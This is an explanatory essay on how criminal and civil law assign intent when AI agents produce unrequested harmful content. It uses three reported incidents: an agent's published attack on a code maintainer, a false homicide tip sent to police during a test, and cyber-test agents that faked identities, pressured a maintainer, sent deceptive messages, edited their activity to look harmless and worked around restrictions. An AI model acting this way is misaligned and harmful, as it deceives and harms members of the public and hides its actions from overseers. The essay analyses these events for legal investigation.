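# Who holds the intent when an AI agent produces harmful content nobody asked for

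## Agents, harmful content and the legal words for states of mind

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents write software, answer email and publish web pages. Some have also produced unrequested content, meaning harmful text, images or messages that no person explicitly asked for. Many laws against such material depend on what somebody had in mind, but when an agent produces it, it is often unclear whether anybody had the harm in mind.

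In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code as a volunteer maintainer of a popular charting library for the Python programming language. The anonymous person running the agent later described its job as "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs," in a statement Shambaugh reprinted in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The person denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand.

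If a human contributor had written the post, a court would know whose mind to examine, but here the author is a computer program. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Any claim or prosecution has to be against a person or a company.

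### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot post anything by itself. A surrounding program, the agent software, sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. The Law Commission gives the example of a person who tells an agent, in one sentence, to plan and book a holiday. Based on the model's output, the agent picks a destination, searches for rooms within the budget, buys the flights and downloads the boarding passes.

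*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents. To be included, a product had to handle under-specified instructions and pursue a high-level objective (the index's example is "make money") through at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction. It also had to work with little oversight and be able to change things on a computer. Customers pay for agents to fill in what their instructions leave out, so a gap between what a person said and what an agent did is not a sign of malfunction.

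MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free agent program that keeps its settings in plain-text files. According to the program's documentation, *Agent workspace*, one file holds operating instructions, others hold memories that carry over between sessions, and SOUL.md holds the agent's "persona, tone, and boundaries". SOUL.md is a personality file, a plain-language description of who the agent is and how it should behave. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports, from a reading of the source code, that the software includes this file in the model's input at every call.

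An agent may have rewritten its own personality file. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them, and each agent could modify all of its own files, including its operating instructions. A combative line in the file is therefore weak evidence of what a human wanted until someone establishes who wrote it. A reassuring line, such as "Don't be an asshole" in MJ Rathbun's file, is weak evidence too. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* classes such rules as soft constraints because they work only as far as the model interprets and follows them, whereas a permission check in the software blocks a tool whatever the model outputs.

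Agents can also act when nobody has typed anything. By default, OpenClaw prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed reply, which the software hides. Separate scheduled tasks run at set times. Yet Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely used these mechanisms to pursue goals unprompted, and usually went back to their humans for detailed instructions even after being told to act alone. Bugs in the scheduler may explain part of that, and the study dates from early 2026. Even so, the finding is a reason to check whether a person set up the schedule before concluding that an agent started itself. MJ Rathbun's operator set one up by telling the agent to create reminders for almost everything.

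It is easy to use words like "chose" and "decided" when describing what an AI agent did. Shapira and colleagues use them as shorthand for observable behaviour and make no claim about internal states or intent, which is a sensible precaution when intent is in dispute.

### Who stands behind an agent

Four parties usually influence what an agent does. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The maker of the agent software wrote the loop, the tools and the default files. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, gives it its goal and accounts, and keeps it running. The platform hosts whatever the agent publishes. Some sources use different labels. Shapira and colleagues call the operator the "owner" and the developer the "provider". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "operators" in its constitution for those who build applications on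 its platform.

One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does by supplying both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent. More often the roles are split. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whichever company's name is on the product. Staufer and colleagues also describe business tools in which the software company cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

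Each party thus knows something different, which matters when the law depends on knowledge. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent disabled its owner's email at a stranger's request. They list five parties who might be blamed, without choosing among them: the stranger, the owner who set no access controls, the software makers who allowed unrestricted access to the command line, the model's provider, and the agent. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that harm may come from long chains of steps, stored memory and third-party add-ons that no single party designed or controlled from end to end.

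Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of a statement on AI harms under the private law of England and Wales, is less troubled. According to the Law Gazette, he told an audience that in most real examples there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI", and that this use causes the harm. Both positions can be right, because it is fairly easy to find a person whose decision led to the harm, and who may have been careless, but it can be harder to find one with a guilty mind.

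### Three kinds of request

If an operator types, "Write a post accusing this maintainer of corruption," the operator has asked for the harmful content, and the agent's role is little different from a typewriter's. The instruction "Make this maintainer publicly regret turning us down" contains no accusation, but it plainly implies harmful content, so the operator can't claim to be surprised when an attack appears.

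An operator who types "fix bugs in open-source projects" has done neither. The agent arrived at the attack through its own intermediate steps, and the instruction neither states nor implies it. Of the three situations, this is the one where it is hard to say who holds the intent.

The boundary between the second situation and the third is not sharp. If an agent with the bug-fixing instruction also has a personality file containing an instruction never to back down, the case moves somewhat closer to implied content. How much closer depends on what a person in the operator's position could have foreseen. Whether the content was asked for can also depend on which person is being considered. When a stranger emails an agent and persuades it to publish a libel, only the stranger has asked for the content.

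### The act and the state of mind

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for legal practitioners, explains that criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable state of mind (*mens rea*). Because punishment can take away a person's liberty, criminal law mostly reserves it for people who acted deliberately rather than accidentally.

The most careful vocabulary for both parts is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes that is not itself law. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states with culpability provisions influenced by the Code. One of these provisions, the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, makes a person guilty of a felony or misdemeanor only if they acted "purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently".

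Agents complicate the act requirement as well as the mental one. The Code defines an act as a bodily movement, and guilt requires either a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. No person made a bodily movement to publish MJ Rathbun's post when it went online. The operator's movements came earlier, in writing the instructions, handing over the accounts and starting the program. Failing to stop the agent counts only if the law defining the offence makes that failure sufficient or another law imposes a duty to step in. A prosecutor may therefore have to prove what the operator was thinking during setup, before any harmful text existed.

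The state of mind also applies separately to each material element of an offence. In a hypothetical offence of damaging someone's reputation by publishing a falsehood, publishing is the conduct, the falsehood is a circumstance and the damage is a result. A person can publish on purpose with no idea that the statement is false.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence and strict liability

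The Code ranks four levels of fault from most to least blameworthy. Strict liability, which requires no fault, falls below all four. The Code's drafters wanted legislatures to stop using older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* says these words "have no fixed meaning".

Consider a manager whose copywriter publishes an article falsely accusing the founder of a rival firm of taking bribes. The article and the damage stay the same throughout; only the manager's state of mind varies. (Defamation law has fault rules of its own, so the example illustrates the levels and does not predict who would win a lawsuit.)

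The manager acts with **purpose** if ruining the founder's reputation is their conscious object, as when they tell the copywriter to do it. This is true even if they are unlikely to succeed.

Suppose instead that the manager bears the founder no ill will, but reads the draft, knows the accusation is false and approves it only to attract readers. The damage is a side effect, but the manager acts with **knowledge** because they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. Refusing to look may not protect the manager. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes the opposite.

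**Recklessness** is a lower standard, which requires consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The manager is reckless if they know that this copywriter has invented stories about competitors twice before, but let the article go out without reading or checking it.

A manager shows **negligence** by failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. For example, complaints about the copywriter sat unread in the manager's inbox, and any reasonable manager would have opened them. The risk is just as large as in the reckless case, but the reckless manager was aware of it. The Code again requires a gross deviation, this time from a reasonable person's standard of care, so an ordinary slip is not enough.

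Finally, under **strict liability**, the manager answers for whatever the staff publish, even after vetting the copywriter, hiring a fact-checker and having a lawyer read every line. The Code calls this absolute liability and permits it mainly for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

When a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. Proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one, so someone who can prove that an operator knew what would happen doesn't need to prove recklessness separately.

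English law divides the top of this scale differently. "Intention" covers a person's aim, and "oblique intention" covers a result that the person did not want but recognised as virtually certain. The leading decision is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). Student guidance from Oxford University Press applies it to an example in which Bob sets fire to Peter's house to frighten him, and Peter dies. Bob probably did not intend the death, because it was not his purpose and was probably not virtually certain. The two English terms correspond roughly to purpose and knowledge, but in the Model Penal Code "intentionally" means only "purposely". The manager who approved the article to attract readers could therefore have intended the damage in the English sense while only knowing of it in the American one.

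### Why civil and criminal courts ask for different things

Criminal courts decide whether to punish someone, while civil courts usually decide who should bear a loss and can often do so without finding a guilty mind. Rane (2024) explains in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the test in negligence claims is whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant failed to take. Contract law likewise gives more weight to what people express than to what they secretly intend. Rane cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had fabricated and given to customers, without needing to find that any person meant to mislead them.

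The standard of proof differs as well. A civil claimant normally has to show that something is more likely than not. A prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt or, in the wording English judges now give juries, make them "sure". McKeown, Keane and Stares report survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean "absolutely certain". Jurors who read it that way would need even stronger evidence of what an absent operator was thinking.

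Some civil claims depend on a state of mind. For example, some American defamation cases require actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Some crimes, on the other hand, require no fault at all.

The Law Commission gives an example from criminal law in which a company hands all its communications with investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements win more agreements and starts making them. No human reads the messages. English law makes it an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but a prosecution would face problems at every stage. It must first treat the company as having "made" the statements. A company also has no mind of its own, so the prosecution will generally need attribution, the legal step that treats an act or state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. Here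 no employee knew about the false statements, so there is little to attribute. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk and an unreasonable decision to take it, which is hard to show if careful testing had made lying look highly unlikely. If the prosecution can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, there is no crime, although the investors have still been deceived. The Law Commission does not assume that this outcome is wrong. Much of the harm people do to one another carries no liability either, and whether a gap needs closing depends on what the liability was meant to achieve.

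## Finding out whether anyone asked for the content

To find out what a person intended, an investigator should start with what that person told the agent. When a company hires a freelance writer, a brief and a few emails usually show what the company wanted. An agent's instructions are more scattered and include the goal, the personality file, scheduled reminders, one-line chat messages and any text the agent picked up from the web as it worked.

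Investigators have tried this kind of reconstruction on three incidents from 2026. The reconstruction of the MJ Rathbun case relies heavily on an anonymous operator's account. In the other two cases, a well-known organisation ran the agent, investigated itself and published the results. Those accounts have fewer gaps, but the organisation is the main source and has an interest in the conclusions.

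### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

MJ Rathbun had submitted a code change to Matplotlib, the charting library that Shambaugh helps maintain. After Shambaugh turned it down, the agent published the attack on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. Shambaugh read the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

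All of this happened through GitHub, which hosts code and keeps a public record of each account's activity. A reader named Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract that record, and Shambaugh published a fuller version on The Shamblog. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The code submission, the attack and the apology all fall within that period. The attack appeared eight hours in, so the agent denounced the person who refused its code at most eight hours after submitting it.

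Shambaugh took the record as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that a program was doing the work, since a person would not stay at a keyboard for 59 hours, but it is much weaker evidence about who asked for the attack. An operator could have typed the instruction in a few seconds at any point during that time, in a private chat that leaves no trace on GitHub. Shambaugh wrote at the time that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the post.

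### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that The Shamblog reprinted, they described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not access the operator's personal data.

The operator had told the agent to fix bugs, set up a website, blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub. The operator could then read the blog instead of receiving messages from the agent. The operator's messages were mostly a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its code submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

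That last reply is the closest thing to a relevant instruction that anyone has published, and it contains no hint of an attack. But the agent was bringing other people's comments to the operator, who could have shaped each answer and chose not to. No outsider knows whether such an exchange took place between Shambaugh's rejection and the post. Whether leaving the replies to the agent was reckless is a separate question.

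In the published statement, the operator denies ordering the attack and denies reading it beforehand. Between the two denials are the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", but correcting the wording of a denial is uncomfortable when the operator is anonymous and no one can question them.

The operator also said that, when the agent passed on the negative reactions, their only response was "you should act more professional". A GitHub comment by the agent, quoted in The Shamblog, partly supports this. According to the comment, the operator told the agent to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for) on arguing, but only after the incident. The two accounts agree on the timing but not the wording. The agent also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself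 this guidance, and Shambaugh advised against relying much on the comment. An agent's account of its own past depends on the notes in its memory files, which the operator may have been able to edit, so it is not an independent check on the operator's account.

For six days, the operator knew about the attack but left the agent running, and it went on submitting code to other projects. The operator never explained why, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. This looks bad, but it is poor evidence that the operator ordered the attack. Someone who had ordered it might well have let the agent continue, but so might someone who had ordered nothing and wanted to see what would happen, which is Shambaugh's guess.

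### Who wrote the personality file

The operator also released MJ Rathbun's personality file. The line "Your a scientific programming God!" appears near the top. Further down, the file includes instructions to have strong opinions, refuse to "stand down" when right, push back against humans or AIs that bully the agent, and support free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contains bans on being an asshole and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

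The file does not mention Shambaugh, Matplotlib or attacks on anyone. Shambaugh also found no sign of jailbreaking, which means using trick prompts to get round a model's safety training. Theahura, a writer Shambaugh quotes, called the file "a very tame configuration". The file is weak evidence that anyone requested the content. It matters more as evidence of how the operator wanted the agent to treat people who disagreed with it, provided the operator wrote the relevant lines.

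The Shamblog sets out two possibilities. The operator may have written the file more or less as published, in which case Shambaugh considers the attack a predictable result of negligence or apathy, even if the operator never intended it. Or the agent may have gradually rewritten the file and become more combative without anyone choosing that.

Several details point to the operator. Some lines contain spelling mistakes and sound like a person wrote them, including the one about being a god and another about the "1st ammendment". The file also instructs the agent to tell the user whenever it changes the text, so the operator should have heard if the agent had rewritten it. An operator in this position also has good reason to play down their own part.

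On the other hand, OpenClaw's default personality file includes text inviting the agent to edit it, and many of the lines in MJ Rathbun's file read like AI-written text. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. They also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it could have picked up other agents' habits.

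Shambaugh should have examined the free-speech line more closely. The operator could not date it, yet it contains the misspelling "ammendment", one of the best signs of a human author in the file. The operator's own statement has similar errors ("engagment", "rather then"). An agent can copy a misspelling from elsewhere, so this is not proof, but it makes the operator's uncertainty about the line harder to accept.

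A dated history of the file would probably answer the question, and Shambaugh had publicly asked for one before the operator came forward. The operator supplied only a finished text. The agent published a matching copy, without the last several lines, in a blog post about its own configuration. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the operator had shown they could upload posts to the same blog.

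### Shambaugh's odds, and the doubters

Shambaugh put a 75% chance on the agent having written and published the attack without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it. He did not divide that 75% between the operator having written the agent's personality file and the agent having edited the file itself, and thought the truth was probably somewhere in between.

He gives several pieces of evidence that the agent acted on its own. It already had a blog and a history of posting to it, and it could do everything involved through GitHub's command-line tool. It did its research and produced posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could by hand. The posts contained obvious fabrications and had the mannerisms of AI prose, whereas the operator's statement rambled, was badly spelled, and used curly apostrophes where the posts used plain ones. The agent also apologised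 and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it, and there was little reason beforehand to expect the post to go viral.

Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the operator told the agent to write the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, offered what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology, and may have invented both the story and the personality file. Outsiders have no logs beyond the GitHub activity. OpenClaw was getting a lot of hype, so someone might have presented a stunt as the work of an autonomous agent to get attention. Profit is another possible motive, because a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN appeared one to two hours after the story took off on the technology forum Hacker News. Shambaugh suspects, however, that unconnected opportunists created it.

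The last 5% went to the possibility that a human was posing as an AI, and either wrote the post personally or prompted it in an ordinary chat session. Nothing like this attack had happened before, and people do pretend to be agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that attributed an estimated 54% of Moltbook activity to humans posing as bots.

Most of the evidence for autonomy, however, only helps tell whether a machine or a human wrote the post. The speed, the prose style and the apostrophes justify the low figure for a human impostor, but they would look the same if the operator had typed "write a post about the guy who rejected you". The main evidence on whether the agent acted alone or followed an order is the lack of further attacks, the apology and the operator's own word. The ratio of 75 to 20 is therefore mostly a judgement about the motives and honesty of an unidentified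 operator.

Readers also raised doubts. One, who signed as Évelyne, argued in the comments on The Shamblog that the attack differed too much from the agent's other posts in tone and concerns. Évelyne suggested instead that an operator who was role-playing through the agent took the rejection personally and prompted the agent to retaliate. Another reader, Giovanni, took typos on the agent's website as a hint that a person was involved in what appeared there.

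The point about tone is fair, and anyone can check it by reading the posts side by side. Évelyne also argued that a human must have been directing the agent, because in Évelyne's experience Claude Opus lost track of much simpler stories. That argument became less convincing within six months, when government testers in Britain watched a newer model research strangers and invent identities to pressure them. MJ Rathbun ran on older models, so the tests aren't direct evidence about that case, but they make it risky to assume in any later case that an agent couldn't have acted alone.

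Shambaugh thinks the precise degree of autonomy hardly matters to the public, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whoever starts it. That seems right as an assessment of the threat, but the degree of autonomy matters a great deal in a legal dispute. By his figures, there is a 25% chance that a person wanted this attack and wrote, ordered or approved it. A claimant who had to prove that on the balance of probabilities would lose, and a prosecutor would fall far short of the criminal standard. A claim that required only carelessness would not depend on these odds in the same way.

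### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The agent posed as a witness who remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. But the page did not describe a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's own account. The agent asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

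The operator was Anthropic, which had trained the model and was also running it in an automated test. The company disclosed the episode in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), as an example of Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes that report's description of the model's task, which was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or making destructive submissions, but the company said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

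The random choice of pages helps Anthropic's case, because it makes it very unlikely that any employee was targeting the police, let alone a particular murder inquiry. It is harder to say that nobody asked for made-up content. If someone tells an agent to invent a task for a web page and then perform it, and the page is mostly a form, the obvious task is to fill in the form. Since the task is invented, the entries will be too. So Anthropic did ask, in general terms, for fictional activity on live websites, though not for a false witness statement to homicide detectives.

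Both descriptions of the request are accurate, and an investigator should record both. An offence of making a false report concerns the particular statement, so a general request for example tasks does not show that anyone's purpose was to produce a false report. The request may well be relevant to whether they should have foreseen one.

The list of prohibitions is evidence against any wish to cause harm, since people who want damage don't forbid destructive submissions. It also shows that somebody had thought about what might go wrong when an agent fills in forms on real sites, and had allowed it to submit them anyway. Whether the agent broke the rules is debatable. Lying to the police about a murder is destructive in the everyday sense, but in a list next to logins and purchases, the word could easily mean deleting or damaging data. The blank name and contact fields are at least consistent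 with the ban on entering personal data.

The same Anthropic report describes an agent that submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission, an episode that Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions briefly. If its instructions told it to stop there, the agent disobeyed them, and the operator's position is much stronger than in Philadelphia, where no express rule covered the act. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in the report to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit that pattern well, because the form was open to the public and no restriction blocked the agent.

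Anthropic did not notice the tip until 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The damage was slight because the tip had been marked as spam and no investigator had received it, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests.

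The six days that MJ Rathbun stayed online are better evidence of what anyone wanted than Anthropic's ten-week delay, because MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the attack and let the agent carry on. Anthropic's delay suggests that nobody was reading the messages from the agent that sent the tip. If so, it is unlikely that a person approved the tip, and nobody was in a position to catch it.

Press coverage is a poor substitute for the original documents in cases like these. An agency report in The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations "impacted", but Anthropic wrote only that it had briefed the White House. The technology site Ars Technica apologised after its senior AI reporter's coverage of the MJ Rathbun affair included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

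### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks where agents had to find a protected piece of data. The testers ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. They wanted to measure the most that the models could do.

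In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without the testers' approval. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives the figure of 9 in 43 for Mythos 5.

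Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, then proposed a harmful change to it. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages directly to other people. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

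As with MJ Rathbun, the targets included a volunteer who stood between an agent and its goal. The evidence about who asked for what is far better here, because AISI wrote the prompts and could review all the runs. AISI states that it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but it didn't instruct the agent not to either. No one had specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people or to limit how they used the internet. AISI explains that it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training, which developers use to make models behave acceptably.

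The testers therefore assumed some limits that they hadn't written into the prompt, and relied on the developer's training to supply them, much as a customer does when telling an agent to book a holiday. AISI had also asked for something close to what it got. The testers had asked for hacking, with the filters off, and tricking people into granting access is a standard part of real hacking. But they had asked for it inside a simulation, and the agent targeted members of the public, which they had not requested.

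In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. For those runs, the evidence of what the testers wanted is the prompt they meant to send, not the one the agent received. The error cannot explain every case, because some agents behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed.

Some of the agents' input came from another agent, not from AISI. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind. An investigator who read only the testers' prompts would wrongly conclude that no one had suggested this to the later agents.

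AISI's security team noticed the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testers stopped all the runs within about an hour. The activity had started on 25 July, but nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

AISI is not certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, needs corroboration just as an anonymous operator's statement does. Anthropic used reasoning traces to investigate a separate group of hacking incidents, and at first concluded that its models had believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

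### What to ask about any incident

The exact wording of the agent's goal matters because summaries tend to leave out the instruction that turns out to be important. Most accounts of MJ Rathbun would describe its goal as fixing bugs. But the operator had also told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so a post about a rejected code change was within its instructions, even though an attack on the person who rejected the change was not. It also helps to find out who chose the wording and whether the agent received it unchanged.

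**What had anyone forbidden?** An investigator should check whether any existing prohibition covered the harm that occurred. MJ Rathbun had a rule so broad that almost any rude act would break it, Anthropic's test had a specific list that happened to omit submitting forms, and AISI had left the matter to the models' training. A missing prohibition doesn't amount to a request, because no operator can list everything an agent must not do. If a customer asks an agent to book a holiday, nobody would infer that the customer was content for it to threaten the hotel. An omission is more significant when the list covers similar risks, since that suggests somebody considered the area and chose not to prohibit the act.

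**What messages came before and after?** Only earlier messages can contain the request. They include replies to the agent's own questions, standing reminders, and text from strangers or other agents. Later messages can show that a person was surprised, pleased or indifferent. Someone who approves of the harm afterwards may have wanted it beforehand, but that inference is often shaky. An operator who tells the agent "You should act more professional" after an attack may have been embarrassed by it, or may have ordered it and disliked the publicity. If the only messages available are those the operator chose to release, an investigator should also ask what is missing and whether better records would have included it.

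**Who could edit the instructions?** The operator usually can, the agent often can, and so can anyone else with access to the account. If several parties had access, the investigator needs dated versions of the file, because the final text alone doesn't show who wrote a given sentence. If one person can write to both the personality file and the blog, a match between them doesn't count as a second source.

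**Who could have stopped the agent, and when did they know?** An investigator should establish when each person could have stopped the agent and when they learned there was something to stop. MJ Rathbun's operator could have shut the agent down at any time and knew of the trouble once the agent reported the complaints. Anthropic's staff could have stopped their test on any day that summer but didn't learn of the tip until late September. AISI's staff acted within about an hour of learning what was happening. Others may also have had some control, such as the maintainer who refused the harmful code, or GitHub, which could remove accounts. But an account may hold the best surviving evidence, and Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's so that a public record would remain.

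## Testing whether the agent itself aimed at the harm

If an investigator finds that none of the instructions called for the harmful content, the next step is to work out what part the harm played in the agent's own activity. The harm might be instrumental, meaning that it serves the agent's goal. For example, an agent might attack a maintainer because a discredited maintainer is less able to refuse its code. But MJ Rathbun's operator had also told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub, and an agent that was only filling its blog could humiliate someone as a by-product.

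### Why the agent's aim matters

Nobody can prosecute the agent, whether or not it aimed at the harm, but *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) argues that its intent still has consequences for people. An agent's intent does not pass automatically to its owner. Someone who encourages a crime can be guilty as an accessory, but only if the other party commits a crime, and a computer program can't. However, an accepted test of an algorithm's intent would make it harder for an owner to deny knowing that intent, and refusing to run the test might be no defence.

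Some offences depend almost entirely on the actor's aim. In financial markets, "spoofing" means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to mislead others about supply and demand. If a trading program places the orders and has no intent that a court can recognise, it is unclear whether any spoofing took place.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, suggest holding manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is negligent or accidental. Intent also affects how to fix the agent. If it hurts people because it overlooks the consequences of its actions, better checks on those consequences may be enough. An agent that hurts people as a means to its goal is likely to do so again whenever somebody stands in its way, and a more capable model may be better at it.

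### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, drew definitions of intent from criminal law rather than psychology, so that programmers and courts might mean the same thing by the word.

An agent **directly intends** a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action could cause it, and aims at it. The aim can be explicit, or it can exist in the weaker sense that other available actions seemed less likely to bring the result about. The result does not have to be likely, or even to happen. An assassin who fires from a great distance, expecting to miss, still intends to kill.

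The weaker sense of "aims" counts too many harms as aims. Ashton defends it as a description of what courts do, since someone who fires a gun at a person's head can hardly deny aiming to harm them. But nearly every harmful act has a less harmful alternative, including doing nothing. An agent that foresaw a small chance of upsetting someone with a blunt bug report could have kept quiet, so by this standard it aimed to upset them. Separating aims from side effects requires a stricter test.

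Ashton also counts necessary means as directly intended. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, an agent that shamed a maintainer to get code accepted would directly intend the shaming, even if the code was useful.

**Oblique intent** applies the English rule on virtually certain side effects to algorithms. The side effect must be almost certain, by the agent's own estimate, to follow from either the action or the action's success. Ashton illustrates the second possibility with a person who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb may well fail, so the passengers' deaths are not almost certain when it is planted, but the test is met because they are almost certain if the plan works. An attack post is similar. It may go unread,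 but if it works by turning readers against a maintainer, damage to the maintainer is close to certain.

Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue narrow objectives with little common sense. Oblique intent should also be easier to establish, since it doesn't require identifying exactly what the agent was aiming at.

An agent has **ulterior intent** if it is already committed to an action should some foreseeable situation arise, and would intend the harmful result when it acted. A line in its memory file such as "if they reject the code again, publish the draft about the maintainer" would be good evidence of this. Ashton points out that a program released with fixed behaviour is arguably committed to everything it would ever do, so merely deploying it could amount to an attempted crime. That worry applies less to language models,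 which can respond differently to the same situation. For them, a written plan is much better evidence of ulterior intent than the mere possibility of an action.

### Would the agent have acted if the harm was coming anyway?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if something had been different. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted if the action had not affected that outcome.

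Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, express a similar idea as a test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

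In an invented example, a coding agent values merged code at 10 and cares about nothing else except effort. Publishing a post about the maintainer who rejected its code takes effort the agent counts as a loss of 0.3, and raises the chance of acceptance from 5% to 12%. Posting is therefore worth 0.12 × 10 − 0.3 = 0.9, compared with 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for staying silent, so the agent posts. The post damages the maintainer's standing.

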